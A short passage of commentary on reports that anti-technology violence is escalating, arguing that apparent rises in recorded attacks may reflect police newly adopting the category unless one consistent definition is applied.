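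Lubrano believes that anti-technology violence is escalating, and the recent incidents make this plausible. To measure the trend reliably, researchers would need to apply one definition to both old and new attacks. Otherwise the number of recorded attacks will probably rise over the next few years even if the violence doesn't, because police forces that have just adopted the category will start assigning cases to it.
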